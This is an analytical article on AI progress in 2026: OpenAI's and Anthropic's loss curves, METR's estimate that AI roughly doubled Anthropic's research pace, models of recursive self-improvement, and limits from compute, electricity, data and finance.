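The value of the later improvements depends on the loss floor, which is unknown. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.732 would remove 8% of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.4, but almost half of it if the floor were 0.7. Equal reductions in loss therefore may not give users equally noticeable improvements.

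### Anthropic's curve has a smaller bend

Anthropic is a useful comparison because a catch-up should be much less visible at a company that never paused. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve. Techkoll reports that METR compared it with OpenAI's and found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

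This is the best evidence so far that the plateau was mainly OpenAI's problem. If the supply of text or the method had reached a limit in 2024, Anthropic should have run into it too. However, only the shapes of the curves are comparable, because each company uses its own test data. A loss of 0.8 at one could be better or worse than 0.8 at the other.

Two years of stored-up pretraining research doesn't obviously explain the smaller bend in Anthropic's curve, because Anthropic's loss kept falling. Faster growth in compute, better methods and help from AI could each have affected both Anthropic and OpenAI. A reasonable guess is that OpenAI's bend combines a large catch-up with a smaller acceleration across the industry, but we can't tell from two curves how large each part was.

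### Why didn't test scores bend too?

The sudden improvement in loss in 2026 did not visibly speed up the rise in test scores, as it should have if a lower loss makes a model more capable. Neither the ECI nor METR's own Capability Index (MCI) has a break at that time. For example, Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI models on either side of the improvement rose from 154.7 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 157.9 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. That is about 14 points a year, close to the pace of frontier models since 2024, though the uncertainty in each score is larger than the difference between the two.

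Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a METR research note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarizes. They think models differ in at least two ways: how well the base model predicts the next token, and how effectively the finished model uses many tokens to work towards an answer. The loss measures only the first. The ECI and the MCI depend on both, because they let models write as much as they need. A company could therefore raise its test scores for two years by teaching models to reason at length, and then keep the scores rising at a similar pace by improving its base models.

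This explanation fits OpenAI's history well, since the speed-up that Epoch AI found in 2024 coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. But it also requires the second source of gains to have slowed as the first sped up, by about enough to keep the total steady. METR calls the idea a hypothesis and says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its reports.

Researchers could test the hypothesis that pretraining stalled and then recovered by asking OpenAI's models of the past four years to answer the same questions immediately, without writing any working. If the hypothesis is right, those scores should have changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and then jumped in 2026. Scores when the models can write as much working as they like should have risen throughout.

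A simpler explanation is that the losses come from OpenAI, while an index of frontier models follows whichever company is ahead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running page begun in 2024, separates the ECI scores by company. The 2024 speed-up appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, which sped up similarly in late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once. Nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes and reached Anthropic later.

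If that is right, the two companies made similar advances in different orders. OpenAI took up reinforcement learning early and neglected its base models until 2026, while Anthropic kept improving its base models and scaled up reinforcement learning later. The frontier index would have only one clear bend, even though each company had more than one period of rapid change. But the data for each company are sparse, and Anthropic's faster pace began close enough to 2026 that better pretraining could have contributed to it.

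### How much does a lower loss buy?

Pachocki argues that loss has been a reliable sign of new abilities. He says that after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing mathematical problems appeared "one after another" in a single Slack thread. Without the lower loss, the same reinforcement learning might have produced too few successes to learn from.

But the loss was a poor guide to which abilities would appear. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. KIberblick also cites a January preprint in which Google DeepMind researchers showed that a model with a lower loss isn't necessarily better. Kaplan makes the more basic objection that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised Anthropic's ECI scores but hardly changed the loss.

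Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve without any help from a lower loss. The study covered 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov adjusted each base model's loss for differences between tokenizers and fitted this formula:

ECI = *a* − *b* × loss + *c* × release date

The constant *c* is the yearly gain in ECI for models whose base models predict text equally well. Its estimated value is 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8–9.0). The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so models at a fixed base-model loss improved 52% as fast (95% interval 35–75%). The remaining 6.4 points a year would come from better base models.

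The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores, and the result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code or on web text. The result changed more when Ivanov used models from only one company, though 52% stayed within the margin of error. Ivanov had too few models to establish from the formula what caused the gain at a fixed loss. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are likely causes, but open-weight developers can also train on the answers of stronger closed models, which companies at the frontier can't do to the same extent.

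Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, if the result applies to closed models. The slowdown may be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve their base models would put more effort into reinforcement learning, a problem that Anthropic also raised. Between GPT-4o and o3, for example, OpenAI gained 22 ECI points in about a year with almost no change in loss, well above the 6.9 points a year that Ivanov found for open-weight models.

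## How much of the speed-up comes from AI doing AI research?

AI companies now spend part of their money on having their own models write the code for experiments, run them and analyse the results, a kind of research labor that barely existed in 2024. The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads from an OpenAI chart that a researcher at the company's 90th percentile of usage used about $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August 2026, double the figure five weeks earlier. Over a working year, that would be nearly $2 million per person at list prices, though the cost to OpenAI may be only a tenth of that.

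Customers and investors pay for AI research done by AI, just as they pay for chips and salaries, so it is partly an extension of the commercial loop. But it could also speed up progress in its own right through recursive self-improvement, in which a better model does more research for the same money and that research leads to a still better model. According to a post quoted in the introduction to Naam (2026), *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown ranks AI that can do AI research as the company's top priority, above models that sell.

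### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on the size of the effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use from 12 August to 29 October, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

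Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

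| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, with other assumptions about how difficult the tasks are | 1.1–2.9 |
| AECI, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| A leading indicator in a private Anthropic report | 1.97 |
| The team's overall judgment | about 2 |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The assumptions about difficulty matter more, and most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower estimate in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

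METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, though this would be the first cause to suspect under the commercial explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7-fold.

Money could still have contributed through spending that training compute doesn't include, such as the salaries of new researchers and the chips that run AI assistants. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more of them. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

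So far, AI seems to help mostly by making human researchers faster. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

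Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Readers can examine the case that progress has sped up, but they mostly have to trust METR's judgment for the 80% figure.

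METR's judgment also differed from what Anthropic had told the public. In its public August report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI but said it had not yet reached twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

The difference matters because a doubling is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

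### One jump or a steeper line?

The main alternative to a lasting speed-up is that Anthropic made one big jump. In April 2026 it gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which belonged to a larger class of model than its Opus series. Mythos Preview scored far above the old AECI trend, but Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on it. Anthropic said at the time that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview came from human research, not AI assistance.

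If that was all that happened, AI's contribution could be small. Models released up to April aren't enough to settle the question. In an invented example where the old rate was 15 points a year, they wouldn't let us distinguish a 7-point jump in April from a steeper line of 29 points a year.

| Date | Gain with the old rate and one jump | Gain with the steeper line |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0 | 0 |
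| April 2026, just after the jump | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| October 2026 | 22 | 29 |

The two explanations' predictions match in April but differ by 7 points by October, so the later models are the most useful for telling them apart. METR's access to unreleased models helped here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos, but that the unreleased models rule it out. METR more cautiously judged that, with the latest internal models included, a permanently steeper line was more likely than a single jump.

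The trend could also have both jumped and steepened. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that a line 1.63 times as steep after the jump as before it fitted the data well. With a ten-week delay for researchers to learn to use the new model, the slope was 1.69 times the old one. If METR's 80% applied to the smaller figure, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.5-fold.

dprkay also noticed that the Opus line had become steeper than the Mythos line, at 34.8 points a year compared with 27–29. Both can't continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. The Opus models may have been catching up by learning from Mythos's answers. dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently.

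These fits all rely on a few models with wide error bars, and some of the points may not be independent. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay suspects that they are different versions of the same pretrained model. The chart is still good evidence against a jump with no change in slope, but these limitations make it weak evidence about how the remaining gain divides between a jump and a change in slope.

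nostalgebraist, who suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning steepened Anthropic's line, points out that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's similar speed-up in 2024, because the agents were not good enough yet. The reinforcement-learning explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered a lot in late 2025.

It fits less well with METR's view of October 2026. A company gets a large boost when it first moves compute into reinforcement learning, but it can't keep raising that share, and dprkay thinks the share may already be too high to double again. Something else would then have to keep the pace up. AI assistance could plausibly do that, but so could better pretraining and a larger staff. The redacted evidence could have distinguished between these explanations.

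### How much faster must the researchers be?

Doubling the pace of the whole company's progress requires a much larger speed-up of its researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add up:

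growth in capability = growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency

Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally contribute half of progress. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithmic efficiency has to grow three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds, they have to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra arrives at the same range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

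Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labor and experiment compute matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor. To make progress two to three times faster, AI would then have to speed up the researchers about 4- to 9-fold. After several months of faster progress, the easier ideas have been used up, so keeping up the pace takes even more labor. Cotra's final estimate of the required researcher speed-up is around tenfold, with wide uncertainty.

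Anthropic's staff reported a similar number in informal Slack polls, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But they voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. People may also misjudge how long a task would have taken them without AI.

A similar dispute arose in the spring, when Anthropic staff reported a fourfold speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as meaning that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, and calls that very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this "almost certainly" overstates the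 gain in productivity.

It is also uncertain how much overall progress speeds up when researchers work faster. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would take a speed-up of about 40-fold, ten times what its staff reported. If the relationship is a power law, a 12-fold speed-up would then raise the pace only about 1.6-fold. On Cotra's figures, the same speed-up would slightly more than double the pace. The agreement between the staff polls and METR's estimate is therefore encouraging but not very informative.

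### When does the help feed on itself?

AI could double the pace of research once and then not raise it further. The pace will keep rising only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

In the simplest model, AI systems do all the research on algorithms and the company's stock of chips stays fixed. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency then also doubles the research labor, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual way to estimate this:

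*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

Research input here means the total research done so far. If *r* is 2, each doubling of that total doubles efficiency twice, so one doubling of efficiency requires the total to grow by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Each doubling of efficiency therefore needs about 1.41 times as much new research as the last one. Twice as much labor is available to do it, so it takes 1.41/2, or about 0.71, times as long.

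If *r* is 0.5, total research has to quadruple for each doubling of efficiency. The next doubling needs four times as much research with only twice the labor, so it takes twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months if *r* = 2 | Months if *r* = 1 | Months if *r* = 0.5 |
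|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 4.2 | 6 | 12 |
| Third | 3.0 | 6 | 24 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 6 | 48 |
| Total | 15.4 | 24 | 90 |

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In the first case, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 20 months, so some limit that the model leaves out would have to stop the process before then. In the last case, progress never stops, but the fourth doubling takes four years.

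The model also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily labor can replace those chips, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, labor replaced compute fairly easily, so extra AI researchers could keep progress going on a fixed stock of chips. In the other version, which accounted for the growing size of frontier models, labor and compute were strong complements, so extra researchers would add little without more chips.

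Training time is another complication, because a better algorithm adds to the research labor only after the company has trained a new model with it, which can take months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this delay need not stop the acceleration, because better algorithms also reduce the compute and time needed for experiments and training runs. Toby Ord, writing in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, focuses more on the time between model generations and concludes that runaway growth is harder to reach than the economic models suggest.

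### Do scale-dependent algorithms inflate *r*?

Estimates of *r* come from years when training compute grew quickly, but the model applies to a period when compute hardly grows. This is a problem if many algorithms work better at larger scales. Davidson imagines a design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in small runs but 4-fold in runs at least about a thousand times larger. If a company discovers the design and then scales up, an analyst will credit the algorithm with the 4-fold gain. With fixed chips, the company would have gained only 1.1-fold, so the analyst's *r* is too high.

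Davidson still thinks the error is small, because companies probably measure their progress over much shorter periods. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the measured gain is about 3.3-fold.

To remove the effect of scale, the company would train a model with the 2026 algorithms on only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the corrected gain is 2.5-fold. The logarithm of this gain is 24% lower than that of the measured gain, so *r* also falls by 24%. An *r* of 1.5 would become 1.14, still enough for acceleration, but an *r* of 1.2 would become 0.91, which is too low.

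Even a small correction can therefore change the forecast if *r* is close to 1. Davidson's argument applies only to measurements over a year or less, but most public estimates of algorithmic progress cover about a decade, during which training compute grew enormously. When Forethought compared growing and fixed compute, efficiency took nearly twice as long to double with fixed compute, which would nearly halve *r*.

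So an outsider who calculates *r* from the long historical record should make a large correction, while a company with yearly measurements may need only a small one. Davidson says he is guessing how companies measure their progress and asks them to publish the relevant data. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but the estimates were redacted.

### Why Naam expects no explosion

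Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but argues that the feedback would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. One simple way to picture this is as an echo. Suppose that every 10% improvement in AI leads, through better research, to a further improvement of 1–2%, which leads to a still smaller one. The successive gains add up to a finite total:

1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

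Here *g* is the strength of the feedback. When *g* is between 0.1 and 0.2, the feedback raises total progress by 11–25%. If *g* reached 1, the gains would never die away.

Naam gives several reasons to expect weak feedback. Real research is harder than benchmark tasks, as his comparison of test results with companies' internal data also seemed to show. Much more code or many more experiments may bring only a small increase in useful discoveries. AI companies have had to increase their resources exponentially just to keep progress steady, so they may need much better AI to maintain the present pace, let alone raise it.

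Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that as a company adds AI agents and compute, it loses more of their work to friction and repetition. A thousand copies of the same model may have much the same ideas, so they could be worth far less than a thousand different researchers. The article also quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each step towards understanding intelligence would make the next one harder.

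Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report, published about six weeks later, makes part of that argument look dated. If AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up, the echo picture gives a *g* of about 0.4. That is well above 0.1 to 0.2, but the feedback would still be too weak to sustain itself. The comparison is crude, because *g* could rise as AI takes over more of the research.

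METR's findings leave other parts of Naam's case intact. METR measured well-specified tasks at one company, and one year of faster progress doesn't show that ideas have stopped getting harder to find. Naam still expects progress to be "incredibly rapid" by the standards of almost any other technology, but he doesn't expect a sudden explosion to superintelligence soon. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

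### Why Cotra and the AI Futures Project expect more acceleration

Cotra draws the opposite conclusion from the same diminishing returns. If ideas are getting harder to find and Anthropic has still kept up a doubled pace, AI's contribution must have grown throughout the year. Better models should speed up the researchers further, which would bring the next models sooner. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds this way, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

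The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, also changed its forecasts mainly because of METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts AI's contribution at 1.7-fold, about five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the group's fastest forecast had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%.

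All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down by a substantial amount. The term roughly means AI researchers so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without them. They used several methods to forecast its arrival. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

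| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

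The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share much of their data. Two depend directly on the staff's reports or METR's estimate, and another uses Anthropic's account of its automation. The fourth method gives December if the staff's reports are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago.

A further weakness of the February forecast is that the group kept only the model runs that matched a result to which the model had assigned a very low probability. Those runs may also contain other assumptions that make progress unusually fast, while the unlikely result may have come from something the model leaves out. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the forecast moved later. The group looked for an explanation of the model's error but reached no strong conclusions.

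On the other side, three of the simpler methods leave out extra speed-up from automation, so they could underestimate the pace of progress. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is useful evidence because METR saw the internal data, though Anthropic redacted the details of the analysis.

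Naam and the AI Futures Project could both be right for a while. When AI takes over more of a company's research, progress speeds up even if *r* is below 1, because the company gains labor. AI could therefore become a superhuman researcher in 2027, and progress could still slow afterwards if the stock of chips stayed fixed. The acceleration at Anthropic makes a superhuman researcher in 2027 more likely, but it is much weaker evidence about *r*, which determines whether progress would then slow.

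METR's main chart doesn't show compounding either. It has one line until October 2025 and a steeper straight line after that, but compounding would make the second line curve upwards. dprkay's guess of 1.5 followed by 2 would be an early sign of such a curve, but the scores are too uncertain to confirm it. Several more models scoring well above the line that rises about 29 points a year would be much better evidence, as long as training compute had not also started growing faster.

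## What could make the gains level off?

AI systems that do research still need chips, electricity and money for their experiments, and the supply of any of these could start growing more slowly. Part of the speed-up since 2024 may also have come from a source that companies can use only once.

### Reinforcement learning started small

The first reasoning models used very little compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from May 2025, cites an estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, costing about $1 million. The largest training runs had already passed 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI then used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as it had on o1 four months earlier.

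A tenfold increase every four months is a thousandfold increase a year, while total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. If a developer had started from DeepSeek's figure and kept up the tenfold pace, its reinforcement learning compute would have caught up with the largest runs in about eleven months. After that, it could grow only as fast as the developer's total compute.

Suppose a company's total training compute grows fivefold a year, and the company raises reinforcement learning's share from 1% to 50% over two years, then holds it there.

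| Year | Total compute | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Growth in reinforcement learning since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,250-fold |
| 4 | 62,500 | 31,250 | 31,250 | 25-fold |

The change in reinforcement learning's share of compute contributes a factor of 50 to the first increase, and it can't happen again. Going from 50% to 100% would only double the compute for reinforcement learning and would leave none for pretraining. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same gain, the gain from reinforcement learning over two years falls by more than half.

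A temporary speed-up would leave AI ahead of the old trend even if progress then slowed to the old rate. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months for two years, it grows 64-fold, compared with eightfold at the older pace of one doubling every eight months. Growing by the extra factor of eight would take another two years at the older pace, so AI would be two years ahead.

In *How well does RL scale*, Ord (2025) argued that further growth would also be very expensive. Ord compared two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1. When the model used 100 times as much compute to answer, its score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising it from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much compute.

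Combining this with other estimates, Ord concluded that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Companies had already made roughly that increase by October 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they had started with almost no reinforcement learning. Another millionfold increase would multiply that cost by about a million.

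Reinforcement learning likely gives poor returns partly because it provides far less feedback than pretraining. In pretraining, a model gets a correction for every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and receive a single score. A commenter objected that a constant disadvantage would only shift the curve on a logarithmic chart. To flatten the curve, the disadvantage would have to grow during training.

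Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's argument but is cautious about the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's charts contained few points, and the company had removed the numbers from the compute axes. In small experiments by other researchers, a newer training method improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was still cheap.

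### Did progress slow in 2026?

If the speed-up was a one-time gain, it should have started to fade by now. In July 2025, a chart from xAI showed that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In October, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. Epoch AI had expected the two to converge by 2026 if the early pace continued, and said progress might then slow.

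Test scores don't show a slowdown. The ECI kept rising at about 15 points a year into the summer of 2026, and METR's November update found a slightly shorter doubling time than before. Mowshowitz notes that METR's study of Anthropic found no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

Other one-time gains could have hidden the slowdown. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from further training of that model. OpenAI then fixed its pretraining problems.

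If gw and nostalgebraist are right, the industry has had a one-time gain in each of three years: reinforcement learning at OpenAI in 2024, reinforcement learning at Anthropic in 2025 and a catch-up in OpenAI's pretraining in 2026. That is plausible, but it makes the one-time-gain argument much less useful for forecasting, because companies that find a new one-time gain every year can keep up a fast pace. The next year should be a better test, since both companies now use large-scale reinforcement learning and have improving base models. If the ECI still rises by 15 points a year through 2027, the speed-up probably had more lasting causes, such as AI's help with research.

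### What does it cost to run the best models?

Reasoning models get better results partly by writing more before they answer, which makes each use more expensive. Ord found that an early reasoning model could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens as its base model. If new abilities depend on using ever more tokens, test scores could keep rising while the best results become too expensive for most work.

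In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* estimated these costs from a METR chart. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given time horizon by the horizon to get a price per hour of human work. At their cheapest, Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. But costs rose steeply near the limit of each model's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. Ord called the evidence "moderate" and suspected that METR's price estimates for the OpenAI models were several times too high.

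Redwood Research used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For tasks near a model's time horizon, a successful run typically cost about 3% of what a person would have charged, and this share had not risen from one frontier model to the next. Even when the analysis counted only successes costing less than 1/32 of the human price, horizons still doubled about every three months.

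The two results differ mainly because Ord used the spending limit for each task, while Redwood Research used the cost of successful runs. To reach a horizon of about 1.5 hours, a model also has to solve some tasks that take people four hours or more, so the limit must be high enough for those. Ord's method then divides the price of a long task by a much shorter horizon. In Redwood Research's data, GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, while Ord's method implied a budget of more than $10.

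Redwood Research's method is closer to what a customer would pay, but 3% is still too low because it leaves out failed attempts and checking. If half the attempts fail and each costs as much as a success, the computing cost per success doubles to 6%. If a programmer also spends 20 minutes checking each attempt at a two-hour task, checking two attempts takes 40 minutes, a third of the time the task would have taken by hand, so the checking costs far more than the model.

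The price of any given ability also falls quickly, by very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year according to Epoch AI's reply to Ord. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. If prices fell 10-fold a year, a task that first cost $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. This decline may not continue, because very small models may be unable to handle some kinds of work.

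Ord replies that customers won't pay much more for each answer. Many consumers pay a little under $1 a day, and Ord doubts that most would pay more than $10. Once their spending had risen tenfold, companies could lengthen answers for these customers only as fast as costs fell. A critic answered that models capable of longer tasks are worth more, which is surely true for programming but less so for casual questions. Running costs will therefore probably delay the wide use of new abilities by a year or two but not stop companies from developing them.

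### Electricity, chips and text

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the largest training run companies could carry out by the end of the decade. Electricity was the tightest limit, at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Chip supply would allow about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP and data supply about 2 × 10³⁰.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year from there, they will reach the electricity limit in early 2029. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but at this growth rate that would move the date by only about 17 months.

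AI companies will find it harder to get connected to the grid in time than to pay for electricity. A campus that draws five gigawatts would cost roughly $200 billion at 2025 prices, including about $140 billion for computing equipment. Even at $100 per megawatt-hour, its electricity would cost only about $4.4 billion a year, so AI companies can outbid most other users. But a data center takes about two years to build, while the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that a new transmission line in advanced economies takes four to eight. Some companies avoid the wait by installing gas turbines on site, as xAI did in Memphis, though turbines have waiting lists too.

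Sevilla and colleagues expected the main bottlenecks for chips to be advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip, and high-bandwidth memory, which delivers data to the processor. A few companies supply nearly all of both, and new factories take years to build. Longer answers also need more memory, because the chips have to store the model's earlier working.

The leading developers may reach this limit before the industry as a whole does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they used exactly half, and their use grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, the recent growth rate of chip sales, they would need every AI chip in the world by about the middle of 2027. If the total instead tripled each year, as it did in 2025, they would reach that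 point in the spring of 2028.

Other customers need chips too, so the squeeze would start earlier. It would slow growth in the leading developers' compute to about 2.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is about two thirds of the fourfold pace.

The supply of text is harder to assess. Under the Chinchilla rule, developers use about 20 tokens for each parameter, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI has estimated the stock of usable public text at around 300 trillion tokens, and experiments suggest that developers can train a model on the same text about four times with little loss. Four passes over that stock would be equivalent to 1,200 trillion tokens, enough for this run.

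But developers now use far more text than the rule recommends. At 100 tokens per parameter, the same run would need about 1,800 trillion tokens, and text would run short around autumn 2028. Developers could then use larger models, generate more text with AI or choose their data more carefully. Better data also reduces the compute a run needs, as Patel and Han found, so the supply depends on the quality of the data as well as the number of tokens. Reinforcement learning faces a separate shortage of difficult, varied problems with answers that developers can check.

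### What if investors stop paying?

Companies can build data centers this quickly only if investors and lenders provide money years before customers do. Investors became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*.

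Three weeks after the November drop, the Bank of England warned about borrowing for AI in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026). According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimates that the large cloud companies' AI-related bonds will exceed $305 billion in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, and a little under a third of the year's spending on AI chips and data centers.

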